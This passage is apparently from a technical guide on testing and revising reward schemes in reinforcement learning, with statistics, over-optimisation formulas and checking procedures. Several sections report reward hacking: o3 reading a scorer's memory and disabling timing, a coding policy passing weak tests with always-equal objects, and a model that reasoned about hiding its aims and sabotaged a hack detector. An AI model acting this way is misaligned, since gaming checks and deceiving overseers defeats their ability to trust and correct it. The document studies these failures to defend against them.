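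Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a common safeguard that stops an update from raising a token's probability once it has grown by more than a set amount, such as 20%. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches that limit at 0.024, but a token at 0.85 can never reach it, because its limit would be 1.02. Random updates therefore tend to strengthen what the model already does most. Before training, this model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. It was right in 60.9% of those answers and 28.0% of the others. Training on random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift would explain about 10 of the 21.4 points gained. With clipping removed, random rewards brought no improvement on average, but results varied widely between seeds, and some were good enough that a researcher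 who had trained only one of those seeds would have reported a success.

Other researchers dispute how much of the gain is real. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, reproduced it on MATH-500 but concluded that the model had memorised the test. When given the first 60% of each problem, the model completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Meta's similarly sized Llama3.1-8B. It completed none of the problems this way on a test released later. They then generated new arithmetic problems, on which only correct rewards gave steady gains. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers made the model worse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the gains to memorisation and investigates how training triggers it.

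Part of the gain may also come from underestimating the starting model's score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers, including this one, and found that most reported much lower scores for the models before training than official or standardised evaluations did. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model does when tested properly. Wu and colleagues also found that the starting model scored much higher without the usual chat formatting, so training may partly have taught it to handle the format.

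Neither memorisation nor Python explains every case. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, report similar gains in Llama models and argue that the clipping effect is too weak to produce learning by itself. But they relied mainly on MATH-500, and they cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that such rewards helped Llama on only two kinds of task, and that Llama almost never wrote code on either. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls the question open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. The case for memorisation is strongest for MATH-500. Shao and colleagues' results support this explanation, since their uninformative rewards added at most 4.5 points on AIME 2025, which was released after the model.

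### Control runs

Whichever explanation is right, a developer can measure the effect with a control run, which trains the starting model on an uninformative reward and keeps everything else the same. The summary of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such runs as "diagnostic controls". For the coding assistant, the control could give each program a reward of 1 at random, about as often as programs actually pass their tests. Rewarding wrong answers would be a worse control, because a wrong answer can still come from mostly sound reasoning.

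As a hypothetical example, if the starting model solves 50% of tasks, the control 58% and scheme A 66%, then about half of A's gain needed no information from the tests. The two halves may not simply add up, though, because a real reward can replace the habits that a random one strengthens. In the experiments by Shao and colleagues, correct rewards first increased the use of code and later reduced it. The control's score also varies between seeds, so one control run gives only a rough figure.

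A control run doesn't help compare scheme A with scheme B, because subtracting its result from both leaves the difference between them unchanged. If that comparison is the only question, another seed of each scheme is a better use of the budget. A control is useful when the developer wants to know whether the policy learned anything from the reward, or whether the result will carry over to another model. It is the obvious next run if three very different schemes all improve the policy by about the same amount. At the scale of Shao and colleagues' experiments, a control run takes about a day on eight processors. Checking the starting model's prompt format and testing whether it can complete half-finished test questions take much less time, so they should come first.

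*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to study the starting model. It compares two training runs of a version of the open model OLMo-2 on strings of random tokens, one with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and one without. The two runs ended with sharply different accuracy. The instruction alone was enough to elicit useful behaviour that random updates could strengthen. A control run should therefore use the same prompts as the real runs.

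### Pooling information from related runs

Three runs give a very poor estimate of how much a scheme's results vary. Scheme A's standard deviation of 4 points is compatible with a true value anywhere from 2 to 25. A developer who has also trained four other schemes three times each can estimate the spread from all six. If the typical standard deviation is then 3.5 points, the interval for A's lead over B narrows from between −3 and 13 points to between −1 and 11 (illustrative figures). This assumes that results vary equally under every scheme. In *Why2Speak*, the standard deviation was about four times as large under one reward as under the other, although with three runs each, that could be chance.

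Pooling can also correct the winner's inflated score. A hierarchical model treats the true qualities of the schemes as draws from a common distribution and pulls each scheme's average towards the overall average. The share of the gap that remains is

w = τ² / (τ² + σ_run² / n)

where τ is the standard deviation of the schemes' true qualities. Suppose eight schemes average 60%, the best scores 66% in its only run, σ_run is 4 points and τ is 3 (illustrative). Then w is 9/25, or 0.36, and the corrected estimate is 62.2%. With three runs behind the same score, it would be 63.8%. The correction is right on average if the schemes really are similar kinds of candidate. If seven are small variations on one design and the eighth is a new idea, the model may pull down a real improvement. The developer also has to estimate τ, and eight schemes are few for that.

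Runs from earlier projects can help with both estimates if they used a similar model, similar tasks and the same learning procedure. Zhao and colleagues found that their forecasts of loss curves improved when they included related runs. When they calculated intervals, they kept together all runs that had branched from one another. Two policies continued from the same half-trained checkpoint share any chance effects from the first half of training, so they provide less information than two policies trained separately from the start.

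## Checking that a higher score means the intended behaviour

Repeated runs can show that one reward scheme reliably scores higher than another. But a policy can raise its score by exploiting the grader, so the higher-scoring scheme may be the worse one. Reward and the intended outcome often rise together early in a run and diverge later, so the developer has to compare them throughout training.

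### How reward and outcome separate

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on programming-contest problems. The reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete test suite with three known weaknesses. One weakness was that a program could pass tests by returning an object whose equality check is always true. The researchers also scored the same programs with a complete test suite but did not use those scores in training.

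The pass rate on the incomplete suite climbed to 0.86, but on the complete suite it peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. The researchers counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the incomplete suite and below 0.1 on the complete one. Hacks began to make up a steady 25% of programs at about step 164. Between those steps, more and more programs passed the incomplete tests but only some of the complete ones. An alarm set at 25% hacks would have gone off about sixty steps after the programs started to get worse.

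*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) attributes the rise and the fall to different kinds of error in the grader. The simplest kind is random noise. If the reward is quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, an answer that scores one point above average is on average half a point better, so selecting for a higher reward still improves the answers on average. Quality declines only if the errors grow as the policy moves away from the outputs on which the grader was accurate. For instance, a reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

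### The over-optimisation formulas

Gao and colleagues needed more judgements than they could feasibly collect from people, so they used a reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it, set aside a tenth of the pairs, and trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised against the small models, mostly with a policy of 1.2 billion parameters and no KL penalty, and measured the results with the large model, whose score they call the gold reward.

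Their formulas give the gain in gold reward as a function of d, the square root of the KL distance between the trained policy and the starting model. The KL distance is the average, over the trained policy's own answers, of log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ], the quantity used in the KL penalty. The constants a and b depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods.

| | Best-of-n sampling | Reinforcement learning |
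|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold reward | d(a − b d) | d(a − b log d) |
| Peak at d = | a / (2b) | exp(a/b − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | a² / (4b) | b · exp(a/b − 1) |
| Gain back to zero at d = | a / b | exp(a/b) |

Each peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd. For reinforcement learning it is a − b − b log d, which is zero when log d = a/b − 1.

With a = 1 and b = 0.25, best-of-n peaks at d = 2, which is a KL distance of 4. These values of a and b, like the others below, are illustrative. Keeping the best of n samples gives a KL distance of log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak comes at about 150 samples. A developer who screens this reward with 16 samples would see only the rising part of the curve.

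For reinforcement learning with a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gain in gold reward peaks at 1.36 standard deviations, at a KL distance of 7.4, and falls to zero by a KL distance of 55. The curve is fairly flat near its peak, so a developer who overestimates a/b by 10% would stop at a KL distance of 11 and lose only 2% of the peak gain.

Larger reward models had a smaller b, while in reinforcement learning they could all be fitted with the same a. In the example, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a distance of 7.4 to 20 and raises the gain to 1.79. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons to train on, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

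The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. They also found that a KL penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping early, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

A developer can't find the peak from the training reward alone. Estimating a and b requires measurements of the intended outcome, and Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the training reward. They also measured only how far the small reward models differ from the large one. If the large model differs from what people want, the real peak may come earlier.

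### Later tests of the formulas

The rise and fall also appears in other methods, but the exact shape of the curve is less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the policies' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL distance. But a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so those data cannot distinguish the two formulas in the table. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions, for best-of-n sampling but not for reinforcement learning, under which the true reward has at most one turning point. If they hold, a developer who sees the outcome start to fall has no reason to wait for a recovery.

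Gao and colleagues left open how the gain depends on the number of comparisons behind the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√( min{ log M, K } )

where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL distance the policy may travel. Optimising beyond about log M then brings no further gain and risks a decline. More data help only slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by 40%. The formula fitted their experiments well, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest reward model, but plain log M reached 0.990. As in the earlier study, a large reward model supplied the labels. The researchers tested best-of-n and a reweighting of stored samples, and have yet to test trained policies or human preferences.

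The KL distance is also an unreliable sign of over-optimisation. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained three sizes of one model family with an objective that rewards varied answers instead of closeness to the starting model. The policy with 2.8 billion parameters over-optimised severely at KL distances where those with 1 billion and 6.9 billion did not. In theory, too, distance and gain need not have a fixed relation. In the ideal policy from the section on screening, the reward equals β log(π/π₀) plus a constant. Subtracting its average under the starting model from its average under the trained policy gives a gain of β times the sum of the KL distances in both directions. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives this result, which replaces the square-root rule for ideal policies. Two policies with the same d can therefore have gained different amounts,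 even of the reward they were optimising.

### Abrupt changes in more capable policies

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied flawed rewards in four simulated settings: traffic control, epidemic response, blood-sugar control and a video game. They varied the policies' capability, for instance by changing the network size or training length. More capable policies often earned more reward but did worse on the true objective, and in some cases performance on the true objective dropped sharply at a certain level of capability.

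In one example, a policy drives a car that must merge onto a busy highway. The true objective is a short average journey time, but the reward is the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, while larger ones learned to stop the car on the ramp. Merging slows the many cars already on the highway, so stopping raises the average speed, but the stopped car never arrives.

A gradual increase in skill can cause such a jump because training favours whichever behaviour gets more reward. Suppose a small coding policy averages a reward of 0.60 when it writes honest programs and 0.30 when it attempts an exploit, because it usually gets the exploit wrong. A larger policy averages 0.65 for honest programs and 0.70 for the exploit, so training now favours the exploit, and a policy that switches to it solves nothing. Trials with the small policy would have made this reward look safe.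 A longer run can have the same effect, so a reward that worked for 200 steps may fail at 2,000.

Recent language-model results suggest that policy size matters, but they differ on how. Gao and colleagues tried two policy sizes, and the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance for both. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories. The policy wrote two stories for each prompt, a 4-billion-parameter judge picked the better one, and a larger reference judge tracked quality. With a judge that reasoned before its verdict, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked near step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy near step 320, while two smaller policies peaked near the end of the 460 steps. With a judge that gave only a verdict, larger policies reached higher scores without this early decline. These results do not directly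 contradict the earlier ones, because they measure the peaks in training steps, not KL distance. The study also did not repeat runs with different seeds, so it gives no estimate of how much the peaks vary by chance.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted a set of simple grid games into text. Each game has a visible reward and a hidden score for the intended behaviour. Reinforcement learning widened the gap between the reward and the hidden score in models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They argue that a competent model finds a rewarding strategy so early that it stops exploring before it discovers the safe one.

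More capable models do not always stray further from the intended behaviour. In a game about completing laps of a track, one untrained model stepped on and off a single reward tile, while a model that reasoned at length drove proper laps and came close to the maximum hidden score. The prompts did not state the goal, so some of the failures may have been misunderstandings. Telling a third model to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22, still well below the 48 scored by the reasoning model, which had worked out the goal for itself.

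### Hacking rates in released models

Published hacking rates depend so heavily on the tasks that a percentage means little unless you know which runs it covers. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counted hacks by o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. It found them in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on HCAST, a broader set of software tasks. METR suggests the difference may arise because the model could read the scoring code in most RE-Bench tasks.

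In one run, o3 had to write a fast program. The model searched the running scorer's memory for the correct answer, returned it, and disabled the timing. When METR asked o3 whether such behaviour matched the user's intentions, it answered no ten times out of ten, so it probably had not misunderstood the task.

Laboratories report rates of reward hacking and related behaviour in the system cards that accompany their releases, but often in forms that are hard to compare. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) reports that they wrote code tailored to the tests 67% and 69% less often, on average, than Claude Sonnet 3.7. These relative drops don't show how often the behaviour still occurs. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5 (2025) come from a sample of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, in which 2.1% of the reasoning model's responses were deceptive, compared with 4.8% for o3. Deception,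 which includes claiming work the model had not done, overlaps with reward hacking but is not the same thing.

These models all date from 2025, and newer ones may hack more or less often. The rate also differed forty-fold between METR's two task sets, so no published rate can replace a count of hacks in the developer's own training environment.

### Anthropic's study of production training

Reward hacking learned on one task may also change how a policy behaves elsewhere. MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They further trained a pretrained model on artificial documents describing ways to cheat coding tests, such as ending the program before the tests can fail. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's real training, which they chose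 because these tricks worked there.

When the model learned to cheat, its scores on tests of unrelated misbehaviour also rose. In half of its responses to questions about its goals, it reasoned about hiding its true aims. Researchers also had it work on the code of the study itself, and in 12% of attempts it tried to sabotage a tool for detecting reward hacking, though nobody had trained it to do either of these things. Further training on ordinary chat made it behave well in similar conversations, but some of the misbehaviour remained in tasks where it acted on its own.

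The researchers then changed only how the training prompt described the exploit, telling the model that cheating is acceptable in this environment. This method is called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The proposed explanation is that rewarding a model for doing something forbidden also makes it more likely to do other forbidden things. If the prompt permits the exploit, the same training would not have this effect.

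The study's design limits what a developer can conclude. The model learned the exploits from documents, so the study does not show how often a model would find them unaided. The researchers also chose environments they knew were vulnerable. Inoculation does not stop the model from cheating, and a coding assistant that passes 99% of its tests by cheating is useless.

Other experiments address part of the first objection. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that models trained on examples of harmless, low-stakes hacking went on to hack in new environments and sometimes misbehaved more broadly. In their coding experiment, Beigi and colleagues did not describe the exploits to the model. They measured its understanding of the grader by showing each checkpoint the same set of hacked programs and asking whether they solved the task, whether the tests would accept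 them, and why. This measure accounted for 77% of the variation between checkpoints in misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. Both quantities rise during training, so the correlation is weaker evidence than Anthropic's comparison of prompts.

The same experiment shows that a policy can stop hacking without losing the ability to hack. When the researchers switched the reward to the complete test suite, the share of hacks fell from 40% to 3%, but the policy's answers about the hacked programs hardly changed. When they restored the flawed reward after 80 steps, hacking returned to 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

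### A checking procedure

The coding assistant's developer can run the same checks on the starting model and on every copy of the policy saved during training.

The held-out check comes first because a program can run it on every copy of the policy. The developer scores each copy on unseen tasks, with tests that training never used, and plots the score beside the training reward. If the reward keeps rising while the held-out score falls by more than chance variation, the run has probably passed its peak. If the developer uses the held-out scores to choose a checkpoint, the final estimate needs a separate set of tasks.

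A held-out check misses any fault that it shares with the training reward. If neither test suite includes an empty list, both will pass a program that crashes on one. A held-out check can also credit a policy that does the right thing for the wrong reason. In one of Çağatan and Zhao's games, a model earned a high hidden score because it never avoided being switched off, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the switch-off tile for an object to collect.

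Looking at the highest-reward outputs can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. *Causal Reward World Models* describes a simulated robot hand that had to open a pair of scissors. The hand held the scissors slightly open and collected reward continuously without finishing the task, which is obvious on video but not from a reward curve. In one of the story-writing runs of Raychev and colleagues, 94% of the outputs at the policy's peak had the same opening line, even though the reference judge had rated that policy highly.

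This inspection works badly when the reward has a cap, because thousands of legitimate programs and exploits tie for the top score. In that case the developer should concentrate, as in screening, on requests that the starting model almost never solved. The inspection can still miss rare exploits and those that appear only in another run, which the earlier bound on unseen failures covers.

Comparing the reward with an independent measure, one output at a time, shows which outputs the reward scores too highly. Suppose, for illustration, that the developer takes 500 of the trained model's programs that pass every training test and runs a separately written suite on them. If 12% fail, compared with 8% of the starting model's passing programs, the reward has become less trustworthy during training. The comparison is needed because programs that don't exploit the training tests sometimes fail too.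 The difference here is about two standard errors, enough to justify a closer look.

The measure used for this check must actually be independent of the reward. Raychev and colleagues' reference judge came from the same model family as the judges that supplied the reward, and it had labelled their training data. It usually preferred policies trained with the verdict-only judges. When a different judge compared the two kinds of policy on 80 pairs of stories, it chose the verdict-only policy's story in 42, which is compatible with no difference. That judge also belonged to the same family, so this second comparison was only partly independent.

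If there is no second measure, the developer can look for what training has changed. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) fits a new reward model that distinguishes the trained policy's answers from the starting model's, then splits that reward model's score into separate features and identifies those that are unusually strong in known hacks. The method gave a hacked output a higher suspicion score than a normal one 86–91% of the time, compared with 58–79% for a simple threshold on the reward. It needs examples of known hacks, so it may miss new kinds.

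Of these checks, only human review can compare the output with what the developer wanted. Reviewers should try to use the programs without knowing which policy wrote them or what reward they earned. But they can examine only a few. If 1% of programs contain an exploit, a reviewer who reads 50 has a 61% chance of seeing none. People also judge by appearance. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. Even attentive reviewers may disagree with a benchmark, as the people who rated simulated humanoids did.

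A policy that rarely hacks early in a run may still hack often later. Among the coding policies with a hack rate below 5%, those that could best explain, when asked, why the tests would accept a hacked program reached 37% twenty steps later, while those that explained it worst stayed at about 5%. A developer who knows of some exploits can ask each saved policy the same questions. Reading the policy's written reasoning is not enough, because about a third of the understanding that direct questions revealed did not appear there. The questions cover only exploits the developer already knows, and the evidence comes from one kind of coding environment with three built-in weaknesses.

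## Revising a reward after seeing its policies

When a check reveals a fault, the developer revises the reward scheme, trains a new policy with it, and evaluates that policy. Each round takes at least one training run and risks fitting the reward to quirks of the earlier runs and test questions.

### Trial and error

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. Every group that reported how it had designed its reward had used trial and error. The review lists this as a warning sign because nobody had examined what such tuning does to a reward. It recommends using a policy's behaviour only to make the reward measure the outcome better, or to tune a bonus that speeds up learning and that the designer keeps separate from that measure.

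Suppose the coding assistant's policy passes the tests by returning stored answers. One revision subtracts a penalty for programs that contain the test inputs word for word. This discourages only one way of cheating, because a policy could avoid the penalty by storing the inputs in another form. Another revision draws new test inputs at every step, so stored answers stop passing and the reward measures more accurately whether the code works.

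In 13 of the 19 driving papers, the reward included terms for behaviour the designers expected to help, rather than for outcomes. One penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

### Rewards that suit one learning algorithm

A developer who revises a reward under one learning algorithm may end up with a reward that works only with that algorithm. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, using a version of Singh and colleagues' hunger and thirst grid world. They trained simple agents on 5,196 rewards, changed one setting of the learning algorithm, and trained new agents on the same rewards. They then compared the two rankings of the rewards with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Four such changes gave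 correlations between 0.04 and 0.12. One reward kept agents fed about 24% of the time with a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 3% of the time with 0.99. Switching between four learning algorithms, tested on a set of 107 rewards, gave correlations from −0.08 to 0.25.

Chance variation also lowers such correlations, and most of these scores were averages over only ten agents. But the researchers repeated the most extreme cases 1,000 times, and the differences remained. The scores add up success over all of training, so they partly measure how fast the agents learned. Learning speed matters less to a developer who will release only the finished policy.

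Thirty people with research experience or coursework in reinforcement learning then had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. They tried four rewards on average. Sixteen of them submitted rewards that favoured an unintended policy when food and water were at opposite corners. The main cause was that participants judged each state by itself and forgot that rewards add up. One participant gave 0.3 per step for being hungry but not thirsty, and −1 for being both. The best policy under that reward is to drink forever, because every step at the water earns 0.3, while an agent that goes to the food risks getting thirsty on the way back.

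Booth and colleagues also compared participants' final rewards with ones they had abandoned. Of 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easiest layout, 15 had abandoned a reward that did better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. The researchers count these 15 as cases of overfitting, although an advantage of only four time steps per 200-step episode was enough to qualify. The test also left out the participants' own algorithms, so it can't distinguish a reward that suited one algorithm from a reward that was a bad choice.

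Nobody knows how far these results apply to language models, whose training procedures differ greatly from the ones in this small grid. Still, a developer who changes the learning algorithm late in a project should compare the leading rewards again, because the one that was best before may no longer be.

### Language models that revise rewards

Eureka, a system Ma and colleagues published in 2024, automates the loop for simulated robots. In each round, a language model reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, then writes a batch of rewards as computer programs. The software trains a policy with each reward and keeps the reward whose policy does best at the task. The language model then receives a summary of how each component of that reward changed during training and writes the next batch.

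In the button-pressing example from the first section, the best of the eight rewards had separate components for reaching the button and pressing it. If the reaching component rises during training while the pressing component stays near zero, the arm is probably hovering over the button, which a success rate alone would not show. The language model can then increase the reward for pressing.

Many later systems changed one part of this loop. ORSO, for example, changed how the candidates share the training budget. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares such systems using BIRD, a benchmark that implements 14 published methods as different settings of the same program. It tests six of them on up to 21 simulated robot tasks. REvolve evolves several groups of rewards in parallel, whereas Eureka keeps only the best reward. REvolve did best on three of the four sets of tasks, and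 no other method was consistently better than the rest.

The study also tested whether revising rewards works better than writing more of them. With a budget of 16 rewards, the language model did about as well writing them all at once as over several rounds on seven of ten robot-arm tasks. On the other three, a single round did worst, so feedback from earlier policies seems to help mainly when a task is hard.

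Revision did not bring the rewards closer to the reference reward, which comes with each simulated task and was hidden from the language model. Over five rounds of revision on the robot-arm tasks, the EPIC distance to the reference reward fell significantly in only one of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in ten. The distance also barely predicted how well the policies performed. A developer therefore can't judge a revision by whether the new reward looks more like an expert's.

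### Thirty design choices and two recipes

Next, the researchers switched 30 design choices on one at a time, on nine tasks with five seeds each. Only four clearly helped:

- giving the language model the last four turns of its history
- summarising the feedback it receives
- ranking rewards by whether their policies complete the task
- evaluating each policy at the checkpoint where it earned the most reward

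If none of the 30 choices had any effect, about one would still appear to help by chance at the 95% level. Four appeared to help, which is more than chance would explain, but one of them could be a fluke. For most of the others, the results were too uncertain to rule out a small benefit.

The checkpoint rule would be dangerous for a language model that exploits its grader. In Beigi and colleagues' coding experiment, the highest-reward checkpoint would have been one of the worst, so the developer should choose the checkpoint by a separate measure of the intended outcome.

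The researchers then built two recipes of their own, starting from RDA, a method in which a model that can interpret images rates how fully each policy completed its task. They tried 24 variants on four robot-arm tasks and chose the last, ERA-U, which adds five simple choices to RDA. For example, the language model describes its design before it writes the code, and a new reward replaces the current one only if it scores higher. The second recipe, ERA-S, is identical except that it ranks candidates by the reference reward.

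ERA-S ranked first over all 21 tasks and ERA-U second. They kept those places when the researchers left out the seven tasks used at any point in development, so the recipes did not win by fitting those tasks. The source of ERA-U's gain is less clear. On the four development tasks, ERA-U led RDA by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the variant it was built from led by only 0.01. Between the two, the researchers added the checkpoint rule, turned off early stopping and increased the number of training runs per search to 40, and any of these changes could account for much of the gain.

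### High scores for unnatural movement

The two researchers from the first section who rated videos for completion also rated how natural the movement looked in most of their 257 clips. Their sample included 67 clips of a simulated humanoid that had to walk or crawl. In nine of these, the policy earned more than 75% of the reference reward's target score. The raters judged all nine unnatural, scoring them 2 or less out of 5. The humanoid thrashed its limbs, which satisfied the reference reward but did not look like walking or crawling.

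The raters did not know which method had produced a clip, but they knew the purpose of the study. On clips that both rated, their naturalness scores correlated only moderately (0.54), compared with 0.83 for completion. The researchers also programmed two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much reward as the best trained policies, which is a better argument against the reference reward because it depends much less on anybody's idea of natural movement.

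In another task, a robot arm had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. A person watching the video could not see the force. Automated judges have the same problem, and the one in this study seemed least accurate for the best policies. As a search improves its policies, such a judge may get worse at telling which of two rewards is better. The developer should give reviewers and automated judges the relevant measurements as well as the video.

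### Choosing the next test situation

Developers usually revise a reward after they happen to see it fail. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, proposed a system that chooses which situation the designer should examine next. It treats the designer's current reward as evidence about what the designer wants, an idea it takes from earlier work on inverse reward design. The system keeps a collection of possible true rewards, each with a probability. For every new situation M, it then estimates

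information gain = H(w) − E[ H(w | the designer's revised reward for M) ]

where w is the true reward and H measures how uncertain the system is about it. The system picks the situation with the largest expected gain. Suppose there are two equally likely rewards, one of which gives more weight to keeping a distance from other cars (an illustrative case). On an empty road, both rewards lead to the same driving, so the designer's answer provides no information. On a crowded road they lead to different driving, and the answer can settle which reward is right.

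The method tends to find failures without searching for them directly, because the current reward often leads to bad driving in situations where the possible rewards disagree. In simulations of a car changing lanes, the method found good rewards faster than choosing situations at random or by how crowded the road was. In a study with 14 robotics experts, it also led to the fewest violations, such as collisions or leaving the road, in new situations. All the experts came from the researchers' institution, and the car and traffic were very simple.

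The full method is impractical for language models because it has to calculate the best behaviour for every possible reward in every candidate situation. A planning program can do this quickly for a simple car, but a language model would need a separate training run for each reward. As a rough substitute, the coding assistant's developer can give new requests to the policies from earlier runs and examine the requests for which the policies write programs that behave differently. This needs no more training, but it will miss any fault that all the policies share.

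### Changing the reward as the policy improves

So far, each reward has stayed fixed throughout a run. But a reward that helps a weak policy may hold back a stronger one. In the earlier example of crossing learning curves, a schedule could start with partial credit, which led early, and switch to all-or-nothing scoring, which finished ahead.

*RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to decide when to switch rewards. At several points in training, the method copies the current policy, trains each copy briefly with a different reward, and scores all the copies on the same measure. The copies start from the same policy, so differences in earlier training cannot affect the comparison. The rule is to switch if one reward wins early and another wins reliably later, and not to switch if the results are unclear.

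The main experiment used a simulated robot arm and a cabinet, with eight seeds per plan. Early comparisons were unreliable because the weak policy rarely reached situations where the rewards differ. The table shows the average success scores.

| Training plan | Highest score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Later reward throughout | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| Later reward throughout, with extra training | 0.339 | 0.019 |
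| Short start on the early reward, then switch | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| Start twice as long, then switch | 0.233 | 0.089 |

The second plan received as much extra training as the comparisons between copies would have taken. It closed about 70% of the gap in the highest score, so much of the apparent benefit of switching could come from extra computing. It did not improve the final score. Even the best plan lost more than half of its peak score by the end, and results varied widely between seeds.

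The researchers chose the switch time on one set of seeds and measured the result on another, to avoid fitting the switch time to the test. They chose to switch for one set of rewards written by a language model, and to use a single reward throughout for another. For the second set of rewards, the paper gives the held-out result as 0.298 in one table and 0.125 in another. The experiments therefore support testing a switch, but they don't give a switch time that a developer could copy.

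### Automated search for training fixes

AI agents can also run the whole loop, including choosing what to try next. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and agreeing with a user's false beliefs, in small language models. The agents could change the training data and the training method, including the reward. Each attempt trained a model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours and shared their results.

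With that many attempts, some will score well by luck or by fitting the tests. The researchers took several precautions. The agents never saw the test questions, and every attempt was scored on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the attempt achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (highest possible score − score before)

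The search maximised the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero, so an agent could not succeed by improving on only some of the benchmarks. For example, shares of 0.6, 0.6 and 0 average 0.4 but have a geometric mean of 0. The agents also had to describe each method before seeing its result and could not edit the description afterwards.

The most important protection was another benchmark that the agents did not know existed. For all ten problems, the method that led on the visible benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the hidden one. The researchers then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so the chosen method's score on it was no longer an unbiased estimate. They tested that method with Petri, which had played no part in the selection. In Petri, one language model invents situations, talks to the model under test and looks for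 bad behaviour. The method's results were better than the untrained model's in almost every comparison.

Other results have weaker safeguards. The agents' best methods also beat the ideas of 28 human researchers, but the humans could not revise their ideas after a test, and the agents' figure is the highest of about 150 noisy scores. The study rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but its tests were so small that they could miss a drop of around 11 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten reported models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. In a further experiment, an agent improved an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 using Petri scores as its target. The final comparison with the released model also used Petri, so Petri was not the independent test it had been in the main study.

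The researchers flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score by chance. Only one flagged attempt, one of these resubmissions, reached the top three in its search. Human developers can unintentionally do the same if they rerun a disappointing reward with a new seed and report only the better result.

### Rules for revising a reward

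The developer should keep a log of every version of the reward, including abandoned ones, with its settings, seeds and scores. Before each run, the developer should record which fault the revision is meant to fix and what result they expect. The log should also include the number of versions tried, because selection bias raises the best score more when more versions compete.

As with the first set of candidates, each revision should change only one thing and keep the overall size of the reward the same. Some faults need two changes at once, which should be logged as a single change.

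The developer should also reserve some tasks for a final test. For example, with 2,000 unseen tasks, the developer could use 1,000 to guide revisions, 500 to choose between the finalists, and the last 500 only at the end. A final score near 62% on 500 tasks would have a standard error of about 2.2 points. If the developer revises the reward again after seeing that score, those tasks have influenced the reward, and the next final test needs new ones.

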